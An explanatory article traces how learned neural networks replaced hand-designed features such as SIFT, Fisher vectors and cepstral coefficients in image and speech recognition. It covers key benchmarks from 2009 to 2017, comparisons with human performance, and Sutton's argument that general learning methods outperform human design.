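# Learned perception from images and sound: how it replaced hand-designed features, and what it made possible and fragile

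## How computers recognised images and speech before 2012

Machine perception is the use of programs to identify what a camera or microphone has picked up, such as the animal in a photograph or the words a caller spoke. Until about 2012, most such programs had two parts. The front end used formulas written by engineers to turn the raw signal into a shorter list of measurements, known as features. A statistical model then learned from examples which features went with which label. Neural networks, which also learn the features from data, replaced the engineers' formulas on the main benchmarks within a few years. The older systems were still much more sophisticated than hand-written rules, and large parts of them already learned from data.

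### What a camera and a microphone deliver

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel is stored as one number giving its brightness, or as three in a colour picture (for red, green and blue). A picture of 500 by 500 pixels has 250,000 of them, and if it shows a dog on a sofa, nothing in the file marks which pixels belong to the dog.

A microphone recording is a sequence of numbers, each measuring the air pressure at one instant. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on language processing, gives 16,000 measurements a second as a common rate for microphone speech, with each measurement stored as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Telephone speech needs only half that rate, because telephone networks transmit nothing above 4,000 hertz and capturing a wave requires two measurements per cycle.

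The obvious way to recognise something is to store examples and look for the closest one, which can work when the task is small enough. A Bell Labs machine of 1952 stored ten patterns, one for each spoken digit, and identified the digits of a single speaker with 97% to 99% accuracy, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*. Each pattern roughly traced the two lowest resonances of the speaker's mouth and throat rather than recording the raw sound. Somebody had picked that measurement because it separates vowels.

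Raw numbers make poor examples because they change even when the object or word does not. Turning up a lamp raises every pixel value. Moving the camera slightly shifts every value to a different cell, so a photograph of a finely striped shirt, shifted by one stripe, can match the original less closely than a photograph of a blank grey wall does. In sound, a person repeating a word will start a few milliseconds later, hold the vowel longer and speak at another pitch. A second speaker changes the numbers again, and a fan in the room adds noise to all of them. A useful feature has to stay roughly constant through all these changes but still differ between a dog and a cat, or between "bat" and "pat".

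### From pixels to a label

The best-known hand-designed feature for images was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which Lowe (2004) set out in full in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. SIFT describes a small patch of a picture by its gradients, which are the direction and steepness of the change in brightness at each point. To compute the gradient at a point, the program subtracts the brightness of the pixel on the left from that of the pixel on the right, and does the same with the pixels above and below.

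Subtracting one pixel value from another removes much of the effect of lighting. If two pixels have values of 100 and 120, they differ by 20. Adding 30 to every pixel in the picture changes them to 130 and 150, but they still differ by 20. Doubling the contrast changes the original values to 200 and 240 and doubles every difference in the patch. A later step cancels this change by rescaling the whole description to a fixed length.

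Handling changes in position takes more work. The program samples gradients on a 16-by-16 grid, rotated to match the patch's dominant direction and sized to suit the scale of the detail. It divides the grid into a 4-by-4 array of cells. In each cell, it sorts the gradients into eight directions and adds up the strengths in each direction, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, called the SIFT descriptor. The cells make the descriptor tolerant of small shifts, because a gradient can move by up to four sample positions and still count towards the same total. Lowe took the idea from Edelman, Intrator and Poggio, who had modelled neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge even when its position changes slightly. In their tests on computer-modelled objects turned by 20 degrees, matching gradients at fixed positions recognised 35% of the objects, and letting the positions shift raised that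 to 94%.

The last step caps each of the 128 numbers at 0.2 and rescales them again, because glare can inflate the strength of a few gradients while mostly leaving their direction unchanged. Lowe chose 0.2 by testing values on pictures of the same objects under different lights, and he chose the 4-by-4 layout by experiment too. Engineers tested hand-designed formulas like this one on data, but a person proposed each change and decided whether to keep it.

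A 500-by-500 picture yields about 2,000 SIFT descriptors. Three that agree on an object's position are enough to start identifying a particular object, such as a known toy in a cluttered room. Recognising a category is harder, because no two dogs share the same patches. Researchers therefore pooled all of a picture's descriptors into one summary. The simplest version, the "bag of visual words", matches each descriptor to one of a fixed set of typical patches and counts the matches for each patch. The Fisher vector was among the strongest versions. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) describes the method with specific figures.

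Their program computes about 10,000 descriptors per picture, from overlapping patches at five sizes. It squeezes each descriptor from 128 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Beforehand, the researchers had fitted 256 Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters, to roughly a million descriptors from many pictures. Each Gaussian stands for one kind of typical patch; one might cover grass-like texture, say. The Fisher vector records how the patches in this picture depart from the typical ones. For Gaussian number *k*, the first part of the record is

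(1 / (T√w_k)) × Σ_t γ_t(k) × (x_t − μ_k) / σ_k

where T is the number of descriptors, x_t is one descriptor, γ_t(k) is the share of it that the model assigns to this Gaussian, and μ_k, σ_k and w_k are the Gaussian's centre, spread and overall weight. In words: take the patches that resemble grass and average how far, and in which direction, they lie from standard grass. A second part does the same for the spread. Each part has 64 numbers, so 256 Gaussians give 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768. The program does this for the whole picture and again for its top, middle and bottom thirds, and ends with 131,072 numbers.

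The final stage, a linear classifier, is simpler. It multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture "dog" if the total is high. It learns a separate set of weights for each category from pictures that people have labelled.

Small design choices in the middle of this chain greatly affected accuracy. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a test with about 10,000 photographs and 20 kinds of object, the plain Fisher method scored 49.6 out of 100 for ranking pictures that contained each object above those that did not. Three additions raised the score to 61.8: dividing the picture into thirds, rescaling the Fisher vector to a fixed length, and replacing every number in it with its square root while keeping the sign. The square root alone added 8.3 points. Sánchez and colleagues offer several explanations, including that overlapping patches repeat the same evidence and the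 square root reduces the effect of that repetition.

People designed the gradients, the cells, the thirds and the square root. The compression and the 256 Gaussians were fitted to unlabelled data, so neither was adjusted to help tell dogs from cats. Only the last stage learned from labels, and it could not recover information that earlier stages had discarded. SIFT uses brightness and ignores colour, for example, so this classifier could not have learned that tomatoes are red, however many labelled pictures of them it was given. Sánchez and colleagues tested a separate descriptor for colour, but that was also designed by hand.

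### From sound to words

Speech recognition followed a similar plan but with more processing steps. *Speech Signal Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Shimodaira and Renals (2013), describes each step of the front end.

The program cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds, short enough that the mouth hardly moves within one. At 16,000 samples a second, a frame holds 400 samples. A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. A Fourier transform, which splits a wave into its component frequencies, then gives the energy at each frequency in each frame.

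The next step imitates human hearing. People hear differences between low notes much more finely than between high ones, and the mel scale expresses this with the formula m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz. The range from 0 to 1,000 hertz spans 1,000 mels, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz spans about 138. The program adds up the energy in bands spaced along this scale, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and takes the logarithm of each sum because people also perceive loudness roughly logarithmically. The results are called log-mel energies. Arranged in time order, they form a log-mel spectrogram, which many neural speech recognisers still take as their input. The number of bands varies. Shimodaira and Renals put it at about 20 and later systems commonly used 40 or more, while Kaldi's *Feature extraction*, the manual page of a speech toolkit, lists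 it among the settings that users are most likely to want to change.

The program applies a cosine transform to the 20 or 40 energies to compute cepstral coefficients, which describe the shape of the spectrum from its broadest curves to its finest ripples. The position of the tongue and lips shapes the broad outline, while the vibration of the vocal folds produces fine ripples, so keeping only the first 12 coefficients preserves information about the mouth and discards the pitch. This is reasonable for English but riskier for Mandarin, where pitch tells words apart. The program adds the frame's total energy as a 13th value, then appends how fast each of the 13 is changing and how fast that rate is itself changing, which makes 39 values. This reduces one second of speech from 16,000 samples to about 100 frames of 39 values, or about 3,900 numbers.

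The cosine transform also had a purpose unrelated to hearing or speech production. Energies in neighbouring bands rise and fall together, but the statistical model in the next stage worked best on numbers that vary independently. The transform removes much of this correlation, so engineers were shaping the features partly to suit the model's weaknesses. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, call this front end "highly engineered preprocessing". In a 2016 speech course at Columbia University, feature extraction was described as "just a big hack".

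Next, the system has to turn the frames into words, though the same word can take more or less time each time it is spoken. The standard tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of steps along a chain of states. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) describes a complete system of this kind. English needs about 40 basic sounds, or phones; "bat" has three. Each phone usually gets three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its state or moves to the next, with probabilities learned from recordings, so it can match a drawled vowel by staying in a state for more frames. The states are called "hidden" because the program receives only the 39 values and must infer which state produced them.

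That inference is the job of the Gaussian mixtures. Each state has its own set of bell curves over the 39 values, which say how likely a given frame would be if the speaker were, for instance, halfway through the "a" of "bat". A pronunciation dictionary strings phones into words, and a language model, built by counting short word sequences in large bodies of text, supplies the odds of one word following another. The recogniser then looks for the word sequence *w* that makes

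p(Y | w) × P(w)

as large as possible, where Y is the sequence of frames. The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound and the second how plausible they are as language. There are far too many possible sentences to try them all, so the search drops unpromising ones along the way.

This scheme has difficulty with real speech because a phone's sound depends on its neighbours. The "oo" in "mood" differs a lot from the "oo" in "cool", because the neighbouring consonants change the tongue's position. Engineers therefore modelled each phone separately for every pair of neighbours. With 40 phones, that means 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 models, many for combinations that never occur in the recordings. So they used an algorithm to merge similar states until between 1,000 and 10,000 remained. The algorithm grouped the states using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the preceding sound is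 a nasal, which it chose from a list written by people, based on the data.

The model also assumes that each frame, once its state is known, is independent of the frames around it. This is plainly false for speech, because the mouth moves continuously from one frame to the next. The rates of change among the 39 values partly compensate for this, in what Gales and Young call a "heuristic attempt". By 2008, a speech recogniser learned thousands of states and all its word statistics from data, while people supplied the front end, the list of phones and the dictionary.

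### Networks that learn their own filters

Neural networks, the alternative to hand-designed features, were already old by 2012. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. With random weights the output is useless, so the network has to be trained. In training, the network is given an example and the error in its output is measured. A method called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. The name comes from the calculation running backwards from the output through the layers. Each weight is then adjusted slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over many examples. In the 1980s, several research groups discovered that backpropagation could train more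 than one layer at once (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

Convolution makes the idea practical for pictures and sound. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the input values they cover and adds the results, which gives a high number wherever the input resembles the filter. An edge looks the same anywhere in a picture, so the layer can reuse one filter at every position, which takes far fewer weights. Connecting every pixel of a 16-by-16 image to 256 units takes 65,536 weights, while a 5-by-5 filter has 25.

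SIFT's gradient is a filter of this sort. It subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, which is the same as sliding the weights −1, 0, 1 along a row. Lowe specified those weights himself, whereas a convolutional network starts with random weights and training adjusts them to reduce its errors.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train such a network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. Its input was small images of the digits rather than designed features. During the 1990s its successors were used in commercial machines that read the amounts on bank cheques. Jurafsky and Martin credit the 1989 time-delay neural network of Waibel and colleagues as the first use of convolution on speech.

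Neural networks did not spread to photographs or open-ended speech, largely for practical reasons. Hinton and colleagues write that the hardware and learning algorithms of the time could not train networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and that networks with a single hidden layer beat Gaussian mixtures by too little to matter. One speech group had to build its own circuit boards to train a network with 4,000 hidden units. Many researchers went further and concluded that deep networks were too hard to train. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because the reviewers thought a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The three were on the winning side by then, so their account is partisan, but it shows that the reviewers thought the field was about understanding how to design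 vision systems.

The more fundamental difference between the two approaches is whether their stages are trained together. In the Fisher-vector pipeline, separate procedures fitted the compression, the Gaussians and the classifier, each with its own objective, and SIFT was not learned at all. End-to-end learning trains every stage together to reduce a single measure of error. When LeCun's network confused 4s with 9s, backpropagation adjusted the filters in its first layer as well as the weights in its last.

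### How researchers keep score

Image recognition methods are often compared by top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. If a picture shows a beagle and the program guesses foxhound, basset, beagle, fox and cat, the answer counts as correct even though beagle was only its third guess. If the right label is missing from the five guesses for 3 pictures out of 20, the top-5 error is 15%, which is about what Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reached with their convolutional network in 2012. Allowing five guesses makes sense in a contest with 1,000 categories, some of them very alike, and the test is still hard because five random guesses would all be wrong 99.5% of the time.

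For speech, the measure is word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly replaced, dropped or added in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone remark in which the recogniser turned "portable phone upstairs last night" into "portable form of stores last night", replacing "phone" and "upstairs" and adding a word. Over the whole remark it replaced six words, added three and dropped one, so the rate is 10/13, or 76.9%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. Every word counts equally, so dropping an "um" raises the rate as much as dropping a "not".

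## The benchmark results that displaced hand-designed features, 2009 to 2015

Neural networks overtook the older methods at recognizing speech slightly before they did at recognizing photographs. The first strong results came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded American English sentences with every phone labeled. Networks could train on it quickly, and many older methods already had published scores on it. The usual measure is phone error rate, which is like word error rate but counts phones instead of words.

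### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

The new systems kept most of the old recogniser, including the hidden Markov model, the dictionary and the language model, but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network of several layers. The mixtures had scored how well a frame of sound fit each state of the Markov model. The network took in a window of neighbouring frames, often 11, and output a probability for each state the middle frame might belong to. It learned from labels made by a Gaussian system, which had aligned each recording with its transcript and assigned a state to every frame.

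Neural networks had only a small advantage on TIMIT. In the results Hinton and colleagues list for its 192 test sentences, the best Gaussian system had a phone error rate of 21.7%. A six-layer network that received cepstral coefficients, the standard input, did slightly worse at 22.4%. An eight-layer network that received log-mel energies reached 20.7%. Its designers left out the cosine transform because networks, unlike Gaussians, handle correlated inputs well.

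A lead of one percentage point on 192 sentences was weak evidence. The next test used harder material, spoken queries to Microsoft's Bing search from mobile phones, with music, background talk and sloppy pronunciation. Researchers trained a network with five hidden layers on 24 hours of these recordings. It transcribed 69.6% of test sentences without error, compared with 63.8% for a strong Gaussian system. Training the network on 48 hours of transcribed speech raised its score to 71.7%.

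The result that persuaded much of the field came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft first published the result in 2011, and *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012) summarizes it. They trained a Gaussian system and a network with seven hidden layers on the same 309 hours of speech. The word error rate was 27.4% for the Gaussian system and 18.5% for the network. Their best Gaussian system reached 18.6%, but it needed about 2,000 hours of training speech and several passes over each recording to adapt to the speaker. The network also cut errors on voicemail from 30.8% to 22.9% and on teleconferences from 33.9% to 24.4%, although its training data contained neither.

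Intermediate versions of the Switchboard system show where the gain came from. A network with one hidden layer that took one frame at a time as input had an error rate of 29.4%, which was worse than the Gaussian mixture model. Adding five frames on either side reduced the error rate to 25.7%. Spreading the same number of weights over seven layers reduced it to 19.6%, the largest improvement. Most of the remaining gain came from using the improved recogniser to relabel the states in the training speech.

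Google and IBM soon had their own results, which Hinton and colleagues collected in 2012. All the networks in this table beat the Gaussian systems, but by very different margins.

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Word error rate, Gaussian mixtures | Word error rate, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
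| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (trained on much more speech) | 12.3% |

Researchers at first gave much of the credit to pre-training. Before showing the network any labels, they trained it one layer at a time to model the patterns in the sound, which gave backpropagation a better starting point. Pre-training mattered less than they had thought, lowering the error rate on Switchboard by less than one point. Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) report in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that networks starting from random weights performed nearly as well as pre-trained ones. They describe the new systems as quite similar to neural recognisers from two decades earlier, but with more layers, 10 to 100 times as many weights, and more speech and computing power to train them.

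These networks all took designed measurements as input rather than raw sound. Google's Voice Input network used 40 log-mel energies per frame, and others used cepstral coefficients or a similar measurement called PLP. By 2012 the networks had replaced mainly the statistical model in the middle of the recogniser, and the front end had changed little (tests with raw waveforms came later). But some of the engineers' refinements had become less useful. For example, correcting for the length of a speaker's vocal tract helped deep networks less than shallow ones, presumably because the deep networks' lower layers had learned to make a similar correction.

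### Road signs in 2011

An early win for learned features in image recognition came in a contest on German road signs, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues organised and described in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They took 51,840 pictures of 43 kinds of sign from about ten hours of video filmed from a moving car. They put all pictures of the same physical sign into either the training set or the test set, so a program could not score well by memorising particular signs. They also supplied ready-made features for teams that wanted them. The most useful were histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG is a close relative of SIFT that adds up gradient directions over small cells of the picture.

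The winning team, from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, averaged the outputs of several convolutional networks and labelled 99.46% of the test pictures correctly. Another convolutional network came second among the programs, with 98.31%. The best entry based on HOG used 500 decision trees and reached 96.14%, while a simple linear classifier on HOG reached 95.68%. In an earlier round, the Swiss team had included some networks that worked from HOG features. For the final, it replaced them with additional networks that worked from the pixels of pictures whose contrast had been adjusted in several standard ways.

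The organisers also had 32 volunteers divide up and label the 12,630 test pictures, and they got 1.16% wrong. The best of eight people in a 500-picture trial then labelled the whole set and got 0.78% wrong. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) states that its committee outperformed humans by a factor of two. The committee's error rate of 0.54% was about half the volunteers' average, but only about a third lower than the best person's.

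The committee and people also made different mistakes. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in pictures so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly vanished. People generally had no trouble with that kind of sign because no other has its shape. Most of their errors were on speed limit signs, whose digits are hard to tell apart in low-resolution pictures.

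Road signs are an easy case in one respect, because they are designed to be easy to tell apart. Other methods could still compete on them. A later entry on the contest's public leaderboard, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*, used colour-blob filters and reached 98.97%, above the second-placed network of 2011. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), the Swiss group's leader, Jürgen Schmidhuber, counts eight international contest wins for the group between 2009 and 2012, including one for outlining neurons in images of brain tissue.

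### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs from the web, sorted into roughly 22,000 categories by people working through Amazon's crowdsourcing service. Most earlier labelled collections held tens of thousands of photographs. From 2010, ImageNet's creators ran a yearly contest on part of it, with 1,000 categories, 1.2 million training pictures and 150,000 test pictures. The 2010 winner used hand-designed features and had a top-5 error of 28.2%.

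In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now usually called AlexNet, in the ImageNet challenge. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on Fisher vectors.

The 15.3% figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full 15-million-picture collection. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, five networks trained only on the contest's pictures reached 16.4% together, and one network alone reached 18.2%. Some accounts, including the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), therefore give 16.4% as the winning figure. Since the runner-up also averaged several models, 16.4% against 26.2% is probably the fairer comparison, and the gap is still almost ten points.

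### Inside the winning network

The network received a square of 224 by 224 pixels, each with red, green and blue values. The only changes the researchers made to the photographs were to resize them, crop them, and subtract each pixel's average value over the training set.

The first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, and the whole layer has 96 × 363 = 34,848. The program applies each filter across the picture in steps of four pixels. If a filter has negative weights on its left half and positive weights of equal size on its right, the two halves cancel out on a plain wall and the result is zero. On a boundary with dark pixels to the left and bright ones to the right, the result is large.

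SIFT did the same job with a fixed gradient formula, but here training determined all 34,848 weights. Many of the learned filters responded to edges and stripes at various angles and widths, much as a gradient does, while others responded to blobs of colour.

The design of the network still influenced what it learned. To fit the network into memory, the researchers split it between two graphics cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. In every training run, whatever the random starting weights, the 48 first-layer filters on one card became mostly insensitive to colour, while most of those on the other responded to particular colours.

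Each filter's output passes through the function max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. Earlier networks had used S-shaped curves, which flatten out for large inputs and slow down training. In a small test, a network with the new function reached the same training error six times faster. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 window, so an edge can move slightly without changing the output much. Lowe got the same tolerance by adding up gradients within cells.

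The second layer applies 256 filters to the output of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges and colours, such as a corner or a texture. Three more convolutional layers follow, with 384, 384 and 256 filters. The next two layers have 4,096 units each, and every unit takes input from all the outputs of the previous layer. A final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

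The 4,096 numbers in the last hidden layer describe the picture, as a Fisher vector does. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared pictures by the distance between these descriptions. The nearest matches to a photograph of an elephant were photographs of other elephants in various poses, even though their pixels were not similar.

The convolutional layers make up most of the network's depth but hold only about 2.3 million of its 60 million weights. Depth still mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error (the share of pictures for which the program's first guess is wrong) by about two percentage points. A network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, small enough for a single card, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher.

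With so many weights, the main danger was overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training pictures that do not hold for new ones. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries only about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels were not enough to determine 60 million weights. The researchers used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

One was data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training pictures. They took random 224-by-224 crops from 256-by-256 pictures and flipped some of them left to right, so each photograph could appear in about 2,000 versions. Without this, they wrote, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colour and strength of the lighting, which lowered the top-1 error by more than one percentage point. The network had to learn tolerance to lighting from examples, whereas SIFT's formula had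 it built in.

The other remedy was dropout, which randomly switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, choosing again for every training picture. A unit therefore could not depend on particular other units, and had to compute something useful in combination with many different ones. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. The researchers say that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, but give no error rate for that version.

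### Data, graphics processors and the speed of the switch

Convolution and backpropagation were more than twenty years old by then, but researchers had more labelled pictures and faster hardware than in the 1980s. A graphics processor, or GPU, performs many multiplications at once because drawing a video game requires it. This suits a convolutional layer, which repeats the same multiplications at thousands of positions. Training took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 cards, each with 3 gigabytes of memory, and went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. In speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues estimated that GPUs made training 10 to 100 times faster.

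The Toronto group expected faster chips and larger datasets to improve the results without any new idea. In 2017 they called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient and argued more broadly that learning beats programming for such tasks. The ablations make it hard to credit data and hardware alone, since the choice of activation function, the pooling and the dropout all helped. But the group could not have trained a network this large on the older datasets without severe overfitting, or on ordinary processors in a reasonable time.

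Rivals quickly switched to deep convolutional networks, which made up most of the entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest. That year's winner had a top-5 error of 11.7%. In 2014 Google's GoogLeNet won with 6.7%, just ahead of Oxford's VGG with 7.3%. In 2015 Microsoft's ResNet, with 152 layers, reached 3.57%. The classification contest ended in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%. Speech groups had moved at about the same pace. Maas and colleagues note that deep networks had improved the systems of Microsoft, Google and IBM within two years of the first large-vocabulary results.

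### Finding objects, and reusing features

Object detection, which means finding every object in a photograph and drawing a box around each one, is harder than naming the main object. The standard test for it also came from PASCAL VOC. The leading method was the deformable parts model, which described an object as a set of movable parts and recognised each part by its HOG features.

In late 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced R-CNN, short for regions with convolutional network features. An existing hand-designed algorithm proposed about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. R-CNN stretched each region to a fixed size, ran it through the ImageNet-winning network, and used the 4,096 numbers from a late layer as the region's features. A linear classifier for each category then scored each region.

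PASCAL VOC had too few labelled pictures to train such a network from scratch, so the researchers first trained it on ImageNet. On the 2007 version of the test, the deformable parts model scored 33.7 out of 100. R-CNN scored 44.7 with the ImageNet features unchanged, and 54.2 after further training on PASCAL pictures. More than half of the improvement came from features the network had learned for a different task.

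Other groups found the same on many kinds of picture. In 2014, Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm took a network trained on ImageNet, left its weights unchanged, and put a linear classifier on top. On scenes, flowers, birds and other subjects, this usually matched or beat systems built specially for each. On PASCAL VOC 2007 classification, where the improved Fisher vector had scored 61.8, their method scored 73.9, or 77.2 with altered copies of the training pictures. The comparison was uneven, because the network had already learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and the Fisher vector had not. Still, for someone with a few thousand pictures to sort, a downloaded network was now a better source of features than SIFT.

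### The human baseline on ImageNet

In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, and a few days later a Google team reported 4.8%. Both were below the 5.1% that the contest's organisers had measured for people. Headlines about computers seeing better than people followed, although the human figure came from one person.

That person was a researcher who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. The screen showed each picture beside the names of all 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures per category. A second person, who practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. The gap between their error rates suggests that practice with the categories mattered a lot.

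Much of the difficulty for people was in knowing the categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of the first annotator's errors involved closely related categories like these. Others occurred because the annotator did not realise that the right category was on the list. The same annotator guessed that someone who avoided careless mistakes could reach an error rate of about 3%. ResNet, at 3.57%, was the first winning entry with an error rate below the measured human rate, but a careful expert might have matched or beaten it. The comparison also covered only photographs from the same source as the training pictures.

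### From sound to letters

Speech systems of 2012 still needed a pronunciation dictionary, a list of phones and an older recogniser to label the states in the training data. In 2014 two groups showed that a network could learn to turn sound into letters directly, without any of these. Alex Graves and Navdeep Jaitly trained theirs on recordings of people reading from the Wall Street Journal. Its word error rate was 27.3% with no dictionary or language model. Adding a language model lowered the rate to 8.2%, close to that of a conventional neural system.

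At the end of the year Awni Hannun and colleagues at Baidu presented Deep Speech, which applied the idea to telephone conversations and noisy recordings. At each moment the network gives a probability for every letter and for a blank. The program merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so "c c a blank t t" becomes "cat". Sounds vary in length, so many sequences give the same word. The training method, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that give the correct word and adjusts the weights to raise the total, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

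The input was still a spectrogram, and a separate language model helped choose between spellings. The system learned more of the recogniser from data, but it outperformed conventional systems only when it had much more data to train on. With 300 hours of Switchboard speech, its word error rate on the full test set was 25.9%, compared with 18.4% for the best conventional neural system trained on the same speech. With about 2,300 hours, its error rate was 16.0%, lower than any earlier published result on that set.

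Conventional systems also kept improving. In 2016 Microsoft researchers made the best-known claim about speech recognition in this period, that their recogniser had reached human parity on telephone conversations. It kept the hidden Markov model and combined several networks, including versions of VGG and ResNet that treated a patch of spectrogram as a picture. *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2017) reports word error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, a set of more informal calls between friends and relatives.

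Researchers had often put human error at 4%, a number that goes back to an unpublished personal communication. Xiong and colleagues measured it by adding the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription company, without telling the company that these recordings were special. One transcriber typed out each recording and another corrected the result. Their combined work had error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% on the two test sets, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points higher than the machine's.

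IBM also measured human transcription, and its results were less favourable to the machine. IBM's transcribers knew they were in an experiment, listened to the recordings many times, and could hear a speaker's whole side of the conversation. Microsoft's transcribers had received short separate clips, as the recogniser did. The best IBM transcriber, whose work a colleague checked, had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had therefore matched ordinary commercial transcription, but on CallHome's informal calls it still made about 60% more errors than careful transcribers with the full context.

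## The view that learning from data beats human design

Some of the people who built the winning networks concluded that a general learning method, with enough data and computing power, will eventually beat whatever an engineer designs by hand. If they were right, the method should also work on tasks very different from labelling photographs or transcribing telephone calls, and researchers soon tried it on video games, robot arms and cars.

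### A rejected paper, a prologue and an essay

Before 2012, "a prominent genre of paper" presented a newly invented set of features and showed that it improved a benchmark score, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A smaller group of researchers, including LeCun, Hinton and Schmidhuber, believed that programs should instead learn features, in several layers all trained together.

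The two camps disagreed over the LeCun paper whose rejection Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton later recalled. LeCun's group submitted it to CVPR, the vision conference, in 2011. *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012) used a convolutional network, trained from raw pixels, to help label every pixel of a picture with the object it belonged to. LeCun later told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that the method matched the best results of the time and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviews were very negative. LeCun remembers the reviewers' comments including a question about why anyone would learn features that could be designed by hand.

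LeCun wrote to the programme chair that machine learning researchers had no reason to submit papers to the conference because nobody understood their work, and that he would tell his students not to bother. A machine learning conference accepted the paper in 2012. His account is one-sided, but he says the reviewers mostly had never heard of convolutional networks and assumed that such good results must be a mistake. He doesn't describe them as defending hand design on principle.

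*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* states, in a prologue added in 2017, that "with enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming". It limits the claim to complicated tasks that require a program to combine many different, noisy cues. Unlike adding up a column of figures, recognising a dog is such a task, because fur, ears, posture and background each help a little but none is conclusive.

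The best-known statement of the view, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), has no such limit. Richard Sutton, who studies how programs learn by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning), concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He calls the lesson bitter because researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs and then lose to people who did not.

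### The argument in steps

Sutton's reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing power gets much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Knowledge that researchers build into a program helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in parts can obstruct later progress.
3. Learning keeps improving as computing power grows. So does search, in which a program tries out many possible moves or answers.
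4. Time that researchers spend on building in knowledge is time they do not spend on learning and search.

In the long run, learning and search outperform human design, so researchers should give their systems only the means to discover things, not what people have already discovered.

The second and third premises are generalisations from the histories of chess, Go, speech and vision. Speech is the most persuasive case because methods that learned more from data and relied less on human knowledge prevailed twice. In the 1970s the US defence research agency, DARPA, sponsored a competition in which some programs relied on expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models and did far more computation. The hidden Markov models won. Four decades later, deep networks that relied on still less human knowledge largely replaced them.

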